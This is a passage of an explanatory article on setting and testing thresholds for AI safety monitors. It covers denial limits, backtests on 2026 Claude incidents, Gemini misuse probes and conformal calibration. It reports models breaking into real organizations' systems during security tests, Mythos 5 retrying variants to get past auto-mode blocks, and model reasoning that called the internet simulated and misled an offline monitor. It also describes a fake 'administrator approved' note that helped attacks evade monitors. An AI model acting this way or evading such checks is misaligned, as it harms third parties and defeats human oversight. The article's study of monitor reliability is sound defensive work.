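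Neither kind of test measures how common dangerous requests are, and without that number a developer can't tell how often a run of denials indicates danger. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer facing 100,000 requests would correctly deny about 90 and wrongly deny about 900. If false denials were independent, three in a row would almost always indicate a dangerous request. But if each false denial has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 225 of the 900 will grow into runs of three. Even if every agent with a dangerous request kept trying, only about 73 of the 90 correct denials would grow into runs of three, because the reviewer would sometimes approve a later attempt. About three-quarters of the agents that the limit stopped would then have been doing harmless work.

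### Learning what blocking does

When a new monitor could block people's work, the safest first step is a record-only trial. It doesn't disrupt users, and it measures how often the first denial would occur. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does something similar with the engineering standards that its AI reviewer checks. An approved standard at first produces only comments, and it blocks code only after a separate decision to enforce it. This gives teams time to adapt, but they change their behavior before enforcement starts. If an agent sees such comments, its log doesn't show how an agent would behave either without a monitor or when blocked.

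A staged rollout produces real reactions to blocking. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and left large organizations for later. OpenAI (2026) describes testing different settings for its internal use of Codex by team, user group or environment, and using the logs to find where the rollout needs adjusting.

Starting with a small group limits the damage from a bad setting. OpenAI changed the instructions for Auto-review on July 9, 2026 and restored the old ones on July 13 because of a "prompting regression", according to release notes quoted in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026). But the groups in a staged rollout are rarely alike, which makes their results hard to compare. A research team and a security team, for example, give their agents different work. Comparing results over time has a similar problem, since a company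 that enforces a limit in March and compares the results with February may also have changed its model in between.

Randomized enforcement removes these differences. For each session, the software randomly chooses whether to block the actions the monitor flags or only record the flags, so any later difference between the two groups beyond ordinary chance is due to the blocking. However, flagged actions go ahead in the record-only group. A company that is replacing manual approval can reduce this risk by having users in that group keep approving or denying actions themselves, though users miss most dangerous commands.

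To choose a denial limit, however, the developer can keep the monitor blocking in every session and vary only the limit. Suppose a random group of sessions has a limit of six consecutive denials instead of three. The monitor denies at least one action in 400 of these sessions, and three in a row in 100. The agent then finds an acceptable solution in 60 of those 100 sessions and finds none in the other 40. A limit of three would have interrupted the 60 sessions in which the agent later succeeded. Reviewers should check that the agent succeeded safely in those 60, and not through a workaround that the monitor missed.

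Testing the looser limit is more informative because, as with Stripe's threshold, a log can be used to evaluate a stricter rule than the one it was recorded under, but not a looser one. A log recorded under a limit of three contains no fourth attempts. Claude Code's unattended runs now continue past both limits, so their logs should already contain many fourth attempts, although people may give unattended agents different work.

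The experiment must include many denials. Estimating a 50% chance of a repeat to within five percentage points takes about 385 first denials, or about 96,000 reviewed actions at a rate of 0.4%. Even then, the estimated share of 500-action sessions that a limit of three would stop ranges from 33% to 45%. Developers can get more data by resampling, which means restarting an agent many times from the same blocked action. They need new data whenever they change the model, because the new model may react differently to a refusal.

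## The 2026 Claude incidents: testing monitors on cases already known

A denial limit helps only if the monitor recognizes dangerous actions. One way to check is to run the monitor on the record of a real incident and see whether it flags it. Anthropic did this in September 2026, after discovering that Claude models had broken into real organizations' computers during security tests. This check is worth doing, but it can easily make a monitor look better than it is, and it can't include incidents that nobody has found.

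### Four break-ins during security tests

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Every prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were online. The models also ran without the cybersecurity monitors used on Anthropic's public products, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

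Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked that company in four runs. In one run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, so the model scanned about 9,000 addresses for a replacement and broke into a real company's system.

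A longer assessment that Anthropic published on September 9 adds a case from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It then broke into an outside organization's machine and read one person's private information.

### What the searches missed

The organizations attacked in the first three cases had not noticed the attacks, so none complained. Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, from 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents within a day.

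To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Employees noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The missed runs included the January incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

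This is good evidence that Anthropic's logs don't contain dozens more break-ins of the same kind, but weaker evidence that they contain none. About 472 million transcripts were never reviewed a second time, and Claude may have misjudged some of the rest. Finding the four known incidents again doesn't prove much either, because the wider search's designers already knew what those incidents looked like.

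Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would hardly help. If reviewers read 10,000 and found no harm, up to 0.03% of the rest, or about 140,000 transcripts, could still be harmful. A better check would be to ask people who haven't seen the search instructions to invent incidents, then add these to the log and count how many the search finds.

Undetected incidents also distort a backtest. A developer who tested a monitor on these logs in June would have counted a flag on the January break-in as a false alarm, so each overlooked incident the monitor caught would have lowered its measured precision.

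A month after the wider search, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, which the company considers much less serious. One began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to report a made-up sighting. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out forms.

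Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Claude models had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form.

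The false tip doesn't contradict the September result, because Anthropic had been looking for cases as severe as the break-ins. But a search finds only the kinds of harm its designers thought to describe. A reviewer looking for stolen passwords and intrusions could easily overlook a politely worded web form.

All four incidents took a long time to detect. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three, which happened in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Stripe can predict when most of its missing labels will arrive, because cardholders have a deadline for disputing a payment. But when nobody reports a harm, a developer has no date after which it can assume the log is complete.

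### Hindsight bias and three ways to fool a test

Once people know about an incident, they tend to judge it as more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency, called hindsight bias, in experiments published in 1975. Participants read a short account of the fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, with a different outcome for each group.

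People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. Everyone read the same account, so the difference came from knowing the outcome. The bias remained in further experiments where Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, so telling reviewers to ignore what they know about an incident is not enough to remove it.

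Knowledge of an incident can distort the test of a monitor in three ways, each with its own remedy.

A threshold chosen to catch known incidents can miss new ones, even if they are similar. Suppose the most suspicious actions in three known incidents scored 62, 74 and 91, and a developer sets the threshold at 61. The monitor catches all three, but only because the developer chose the threshold to do so. If a fourth incident is similar to the others, it has a one-in-four chance of scoring lowest, because it is equally likely to hold any of the four ranks. If it does score lowest, the monitor will probably miss it, because the threshold is just below the lowest known score. In general, a threshold set just below the lowest of n known incident scores misses the next similar incident with a probability of about 1/(n + 1), even though its measured miss rate is zero. The developer can detect this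 problem only by testing the monitor on incidents that weren't used to choose the threshold.

Reviewers who know that the Mythos 5 run ended in a break-in will see its early steps as alarming, though plenty of harmless exercises may contain similar steps. To test whether reviewers would have stopped the run without knowing the outcome, researchers can cut the transcript before any harm occurs and mix it with transcripts of ordinary runs cut at comparable points. If reviewers stop the ordinary runs just as often, their decision to stop the Mythos 5 run doesn't show that they recognized the danger.

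A test that lets a blocking monitor read the whole transcript gives it information that wouldn't have been available when it had to act. Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package at about its 67th action, but outside systems didn't install it until after the 1,400th. A blocking monitor has to decide at about action 67, so a fair test has to feed it the transcript one action at a time.

A developer can avoid one of these errors and still make another. For example, hiding an incident's outcome from reviewers doesn't help if the developer then sets the threshold to match their verdict on that one case.

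### What Anthropic's retrospective test found

Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents, including a new classifier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the classifier detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run.

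The other monitors served other purposes. The cyber classifiers stop customers from using Claude for hacking, and auto mode blocks risky actions in Claude Code. An offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards, mainly for deliberate sabotage but also for unusually reckless behavior.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocking monitor | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
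| Cyber classifiers | Block it at the start | Block it at the start | Block it at the start |
| Auto mode | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% of actions | Denies 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions and would probably miss it | Catches it, but only because of the model's later remarks | Flags about 50% of actions in the attack |

Anthropic built the new monitor in response to these incidents, so its success on them is the least surprising result in the table. The test was still necessary, because a monitor that failed on these cases would be useless. But passing it doesn't show how well the monitor would work on a different kind of incident. The false police tip, for example, involved no escape, and the model's task was to use live websites. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches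 such behavior.

Even if nobody had fitted the monitor to the incidents, three successes would be little evidence of a high detection rate. A monitor that catches only 37% of such incidents has about a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). To rule out a detection rate below 90% with the same confidence, a monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 incidents. These calculations assume the incidents are independent, but all three came from the same company's exercises and involved the same sort of misconfiguration, so they provide somewhat less evidence than three independent incidents would.

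The cyber classifiers also caught all three incidents, but they were detecting hacking in general, which was the assigned task, and not the moment when it reached a real victim. They flagged each transcript within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), where the instructions told the model to hack something. When Anthropic hid the instructions and ran the classifiers on the actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

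For that reason, Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests. If the classifiers had stopped every run in the first search, they would have ended about 23,500 exercises for each of the six runs that attacked a real system. The result is more relevant to Anthropic's public products, where a request to attack a company is itself a warning sign. It supports Anthropic's view that outsiders would struggle to carry out such an attack with a guarded version of Claude.

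Auto mode is a fairer test because Anthropic didn't design it for these incidents. The company judges that it would have stopped two of the three, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The exercise's instructions seem to have had the opposite effect here. Auto mode's rules allow the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that the internal model's run looked too much like a normal one.

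For Mythos 5, the percentage of actions denied is only indirect evidence about whether auto mode would have denied the upload itself, because the model spent most of its session trying to open email accounts and find a phone number. The percentage does affect how soon auto mode would have turned to a person, which it does after three denials in a row. If each action had the same independent chance of denial, Mythos 5 would have reached that limit after about seven actions on average and Opus 4.7 after about eleven. The internal model would have needed about 3,100 actions, more than twice the length of its run. Real denials probably cluster, which would lower all three figures.

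The offline monitor's results are the most informative because it failed. It treated Mythos 5's activity as permitted because the model's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

The two incidents suggest opposite answers about whether a monitor should see a model's reasoning. Taken alone, the Mythos 5 incident suggests that it never should, a choice Anthropic had already made for auto mode so that the agent's explanations couldn't sway the monitor. But in the internal research model's incident, the offline monitor raised no flags on the actions or their results. It caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had reached a real company. Without the reasoning, the monitor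 would probably have caught Mythos 5 and missed the internal model.

That catch also came late. The internal model began breaking into the company's system at about action 770 and recognized the company at action 1,238. A late catch is acceptable for an offline monitor, which is meant to find harm afterwards, but it is not evidence that a blocking monitor could have prevented the break-in.

Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and counting a flag from either version, would catch all three incidents. But a developer would be choosing that rule after seeing the results, and the combined monitor would raise more false alarms than either version alone. Anthropic's test can't measure the increase, because every transcript in it came from a run that went wrong.

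### After the block

The transcripts record what the models did when nothing stopped them. To find out what they would have done after a denial, Anthropic used resampling, which restarts a model from a chosen point in its old transcript. Researchers can also edit the transcript first to see how the change affects the model's behavior. Another Claude model usually simulates the results of each action.

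Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after auto mode blocked it, but it kept gathering information. The internal research model rarely tried to continue. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions to get around the block, and auto mode blocked it again.

Auto mode could therefore have denied an attempt without preventing the action, because Mythos 5 could try again. If auto mode denied each attempt with an independent probability of 66%, at least one of three attempts would get through 71% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the attempts Anthropic saw were simple variations on the blocked action. Anthropic believes auto mode would have been broadly successful, but it ran only a limited number of these tests and doesn't know how often Mythos 5 would have found a way through.

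Short continuations can also make a block look more effective than it is. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task. The effect faded as the model took further turns:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

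The effect of a denial message may fade in the same way. A researcher who checked only the next action after a block would record a figure like the 90%, even though the model might resume the attack a few turns later.

Each original transcript also shows only one of the ways a run could have gone. The internal research model stopped on its own after it recognized a real company, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models respond better. When researchers later restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop was probably lucky. If every further ten actions gave another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to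 the truth.

Resampling is more trustworthy for comparing conditions than for measuring a rate. For example, Opus 4.7 acted against the target in 69% of runs, and in 67% when Anthropic inserted a record showing that the target was an established business. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. AI graders judged these runs, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort every condition in a similar way, so the differences between conditions can be sound even if the individual percentages are wrong.

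Anthropic also warns that a restarted model inherits everything earlier in the transcript, so it may misbehave partly because it has been misbehaving already. This matters most when researchers put a new model into an old model's transcript. Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every restart from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but almost always went ahead in restarts from the point where the internal research model began attacking its neighbors. Each result covers a single turn and follows hundreds of words and actions that Opus 5 did not choose, so neither is a good estimate of how often it would attack a real system.

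For a better estimate, Anthropic let the models start from the beginning in simulated exercises that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A developer can conclude that the newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but can't use 31% as the base rate for setting a threshold, because the AI system that ran the exercises was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, and whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

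### Cases the developers have not seen

The best protection against fitting a monitor to known cases is a held-out test, which uses cases the monitor's developers have never seen. Apollo Research's trial of auto mode, described earlier, included such a test. Anthropic says its engineers had strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

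On the held-out attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Suppose there were 1,000 such attacks and the old classifier missed 120. The new one would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the other 880. If Apollo had retested only the 120 old misses, it would have found the 60 gains but none of the 18 losses. A company that repairs a monitor after an incident and then tests it only on that incident can overlook new misses in the same way.

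Held-out attacks from the same testers still reflect those testers' habits, and the set loses its value once engineers have studied the results and adjusted the classifier to them. Anthropic also cautions against treating the classifier's final miss rate of 7% as its rate on real traffic, because Apollo wrote the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The break-ins came from models pursuing a task that Anthropic had given them, not from an attacker looking for weaknesses, so a monitor could do well against Apollo's attacks and still accept a model's mistaken belief that its victim was imaginary.

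Anthropic could use its own material for a held-out test closer to the incidents. It ran the cyber classifiers and auto mode only on the first three break-ins, so the fourth could test any monitor whose engineers had not looked at it during design. The simulated exercises provide many more cases. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 123 of them, and a monitor that caught 111 of those would have a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 94%. The harmless runs from the same exercises could be used to measure the missing false positive rate. All of this evidence would still come from one family of scenarios, so it would be wise to develop the monitor on some kinds of exercise and test it on others.

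Outsiders need other figures to judge a monitor. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of invented attacks that the monitor sends to human reviewers, and the share of those that the reviewers escalate. The overall detection rate is roughly the product of the three. If a company monitors 90% of outputs, the monitor sends 80% of attacks to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 70% of those, the company detects only about half of all attacks. A retrospective test like Anthropic's measures only the share that the monitor sends to reviewers.

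Human review can fail even when the monitor works. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. The same recommendations include publishing the time between an attack and its detection, which would have been months for the four break-ins.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, because outsiders can't examine the incidents through published figures. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information. METR may therefore find cases that Anthropic's own searches missed.

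## Gemini's misuse probes: thresholds that meet new kinds of traffic

A monitor can do well on cases its developers have never seen and still fail later because the traffic it meets has changed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Like the linear probe described earlier, these monitors read a language model's internal numbers and take little compute to run. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older version of Google's language model, and the findings informed the probes that Google later put into its Gemini products.

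### How Google chose the threshold

The researchers trained the probes almost entirely on short requests, then set each probe's threshold on separate short requests, 8,283 ordinary ones and 483 attacks. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error:

weighted error = (50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate) ÷ 55

One percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten points of misses, because Kramár and colleagues wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary requests, which vastly outnumber attacks.

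The importance these weights give to a single missed attack depends on how common attacks are. In a million requests, one point of false positives is about 10,000 false alarms. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, ten points of misses are 10 attacks, so under these weights a missed attack counts about as much as 1,000 false alarms. If attacks become ten times as common, it counts only about as much as 100. A developer who leaves the formula alone has then lowered the value placed on stopping each attack, probably without noticing.

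The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because they considered the miss rate too high. With the probe design they eventually selected, the change reduced the share of short attacks missed from 17% to 9% and increased the share of ordinary short requests flagged from 0.2% to 0.7%.

### From short requests to 900,000 tokens

To test long inputs, the researchers combined short requests with large amounts of public code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. They discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the requests inside them also appeared in the short training data.

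The table compares five designs, each with a threshold chosen on short inputs:

| How the probe combines token scores | Harmless short flagged | Harmless long flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest single tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
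| Weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The designs perform similarly on short inputs, so a developer couldn't tell from those two columns that some of them are useless on long ones. Averaging fails on long inputs because it dilutes the attack. A 50-token request inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code makes up less than 0.01% of a plain average. The weighted average learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but it still spreads its weight over the whole input.

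Taking the highest score has the opposite problem, because a longer input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold. A 1,000-token request would then cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token request 8.6% of the time. (The 82% in the table comes from a version that adds up the highest scores from 20 separate scoring formulas. A version with half as many flagged 7.8%.)

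The researchers selected the ten-token window, which ignores isolated high scores but doesn't average over the whole input. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The published percentages are consistent with the selected probe missing seven of 231 long attacks in the test set, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%, still far below 88%.

The selected probe solved the problem of length but not other changes in traffic. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and 42% of those that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge the requests itself, missed 14% and 21%, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probe. The researchers therefore tested a combination with two thresholds, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes about 8% of requests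 to Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the uncertainty was large.

Monitors that are language models can also fail on long inputs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agents' transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. Two of its seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop.

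### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the log and the cases the threshold will be applied to. It can affect the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between score and harm.

A probe's miss rate can change when its inputs change, even if the probe and its threshold stay the same. Suppose a developer uses the weighted-average probe from the table, and 1% of attacks are long. Its overall miss rate is 0.99 × 10.0% + 0.01 × 87.9%, or about 11%. If 20% of attacks are long a year later, the miss rate is about 26%. The developer can tell without labels that inputs have become longer, but needs labeled long attacks to measure the effect on the miss rate.

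**A different base rate.** Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the base rate of harmful requests rises from 0.1% to 1% and neither error rate changes, the share of all traffic that the monitor flags rises from 1.09% to 1.89%. A developer who trusts the error rates can calculate the new base rate from the flagged share. But the flagged share would also be 1.89% if the base rate had stayed at 0.1% and the false positive rate had risen to 1.8%. Without labels, the developer can't tell whether harmful requests or false positives have increased.

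Requests with the same score can become more likely to be harmful. Suppose 10,000 requests score just below the threshold each month, and 10 of them are harmful. Attackers then learn to present their requests as homework, and 100 of the 10,000 are harmful. If the number of requests at each score stays the same, no statistic based on scores alone will reveal the change. Reviewers who read a random 500 of these requests each month would have found a harmful one in about two months out of five before the change, and would find about five a month afterward.

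Confusing these leads to the wrong fix. For example, when the share of flagged requests rises, lowering the threshold makes sense if attacks have become more common, but not if the monitor has begun to flag harmless requests.

### A new model under an old threshold

A model update can change the relation between score and harm even if users behave as before, because a probe reads the model's internal numbers and a new version computes different ones. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one other test.

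In the worst case, an update of the open model Mistral 7B raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. A different Mistral update made the probe too lenient, cutting its detection rate from 73.8% to 36.5%. The extra false positives would at least lead to complaints, but a developer could easily take the drop in flags after the second update as a good sign.

The AUROC, a common measure of a monitor's quality, did not reveal any of these failures. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and in the worst case it moved only from 0.917 to 0.911. If an update adds ten points to every score, the order of the prompts and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts may now be above the threshold.

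Eight of the 11 failures came from the first nine tests, in most of which a chat-trained version replaced the raw model. The other nine tests covered later training steps and new releases, and produced the other three failures. The two groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the gap doesn't prove that ordinary releases are safer. All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

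In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3%. Duan recommends rechecking every monitor by default after fine-tuning. But under Duan's criteria, none of the probes in Shire and Kim's 18 tests would have counted as out of date. AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks inputs, so a developer should still check the threshold after quantizing a model.

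The check requires only the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. The developer runs them through the new model and counts how many the probe flags. Across 156 tests at various depths in the models, this found 94% of the probes whose false positive rate had doubled or halved, while the AUROC criteria found 2%. Choosing a new threshold on 1,000 such prompts brought the false positive rate back to within a few percent of its target. Doing so can't repair detection, because the prompts contain no attacks. After the worst Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

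### Turning labeled cases into a guarantee

Conformal calibration uses a set of labeled harmful cases to choose a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies it to monitors that block an agent's actions. The developer scores n harmful cases, sorts them from lowest to highest, and multiplies n + 1 by the miss rate they will accept. The result, rounded down, is the threshold score's position in the list. With 99 cases and a 5% target, the position is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the monitor blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest case.

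The guarantee uses the same counting argument as the earlier example of three known incidents. If the next harmful case resembles the 99 old ones, there is a 5% chance that its score will rank among the lowest five of the 100, where the monitor would miss it. This is true regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is.

The strictest threshold this method can choose is the lowest known score, which has the miss rate of 1/(n + 1) from that example. If the target miss rate is smaller, the method gives position zero, and only blocking everything meets the target.

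| Labeled harmful cases | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 52 | 1.9% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic collected for auto mode could therefore support a guarantee of 1.9% at best, even with a monitor that gives scores. A developer who wants a guarantee of 0.1% needs 999 such actions.

The guarantee also holds only on average across many developers who each collect their own cases. One unlucky developer may have an unusually high lowest score. With 52 cases and the strictest threshold, there is a 7% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI systems that vote on changes to computer infrastructure, and sets their thresholds from the upper confidence limit of an estimated error rate instead of the estimate itself. Under that stricter standard, a developer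 who wants to be 95% sure of a miss rate below 5% needs 59 cases instead of 19.

A guaranteed miss rate does not limit false alarms. Ray asked 23 AI models to score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a public security test for agents. Of these, 35 were attacks. Half of the attacks, 17 or 18 cases, were too few for calibration to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% without blocking everything, so all 23 models had to do that. With a 10% target, one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

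A better monitor can meet the same target while blocking far fewer harmless actions. On another set of 60 actions, again with a target miss rate of 10%, a model that separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly blocked 3% of the harmless ones, while a model that did little better than guessing had to block them all. Because both met the target, a developer who advertises a guaranteed miss rate should publish the false positive rate beside it.

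The probe can miss any of the harmful actions an agent takes in a session. To limit the risk of a miss to 5% in a session with up to 20 harmful actions, Ray's basic method divides 5% by 20. The miss rate for each action must then be at most 0.25%, which requires 399 calibration cases. If sessions later grow to 200 harmful actions, the same threshold limits the risk only to 50%. The developer can avoid the division by calibrating on whole sessions and using the lowest-scoring harmful action in each. Nineteen sessions are then enough for the 5% limit, provided future sessions resemble them in length and content.

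### When old cases stop resembling new ones

The counting argument assumes that the old and new harmful cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any order. Cases drawn independently from an unchanging source are exchangeable. Harmless cases don't have to be, so a change in the base rate or in harmless traffic doesn't affect the guaranteed miss rate, though it may produce many more false alarms.

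A model update can suddenly make the assumption false. The probe missed 26% of harmful prompts before the Mistral update that halved detection, and 63% afterwards. A developer who had guaranteed the 26% figure before the update would have seen the same increase, even with thousands of labeled cases.

Conditions can also change within one task. If most of the labeled cases come from the first 20 actions of a session, they provide little evidence about action 500, when the agent's transcript is far longer and a harmful step is a small part of what the monitor reads. Developers can at least compare scores for early and late actions, and label some harmful cases from each.

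Attackers change the cases on purpose. Ray added a 16-token note to the attacks to claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. A developer who knows the maximum increase an attacker can cause can subtract it from the target miss rate before calibrating. But if the target is 5% and the attack adds 20 points, the adjusted target is below zero, and the monitor again has to block everything.

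Blocking also changes what an agent does next, so runs without blocking were a poor guide to setting denial limits. Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo sessions with and without monitors. Without a monitor, 4.7% of attacks succeeded. A strict monitor cut this to 0.4% by blocking 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 25% to 18%. With a more lenient monitor, which blocked 12% of actions, 3.2% of attacks succeeded.

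In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, the lenient monitor prevented 29 successful attacks, but another 22 succeeded only when it was present. Ray takes those 22 as evidence that a block can lead an agent to do something worse. Some could be due to chance if the agent doesn't behave identically each time. Either way, the old cases came from sessions without blocks and may not resemble the harmful actions that follow a block. Ray proves that records without blocking, however many there are, can't in general determine how safe and useful an agent will be once blocking begins.

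### Reweighting and online adjustment

When only the mix of inputs has changed, a developer can reweight the old cases, much as Stripe weights its payments. Suppose the developer has labeled 100 attacks, 10 of them long, and long inputs have risen from 10% to 50% of traffic. Each long attack now counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5 cases and each short one as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Because the weights are uneven, the 100 attacks give an estimate only about as precise as 36 equally weighted ones would. Reweighting can't help if none of the 100 attacks were long. It also assumes that long inputs are as likely to be harmful as before, which the developer can't check without new labels.

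Online adjustment doesn't require the developer to know what has changed. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a rule in 2021 that corrects a conformal threshold after every outcome:

new working target = old working target + step size × (desired miss rate − outcome)

The outcome is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. With a desired miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working target by 0.0095, which makes the monitor stricter, and each catch raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when the monitor misses one harmful case in 20. Over a long period the average miss rate approaches 5% no matter how the traffic changes, although the miss rate can be much higher for a while after a sudden change.

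The rule is hard to use for a safety monitor because it requires someone to report the misses. If nobody reports them, the software records only catches and keeps making the monitor more lenient. A hundred catches in a row would raise the working target from 5% to 10%. The rule is much better suited to controlling false alarms, since reviewers can see every flag and judge whether it was correct.

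### Expiry dates and rolling baselines

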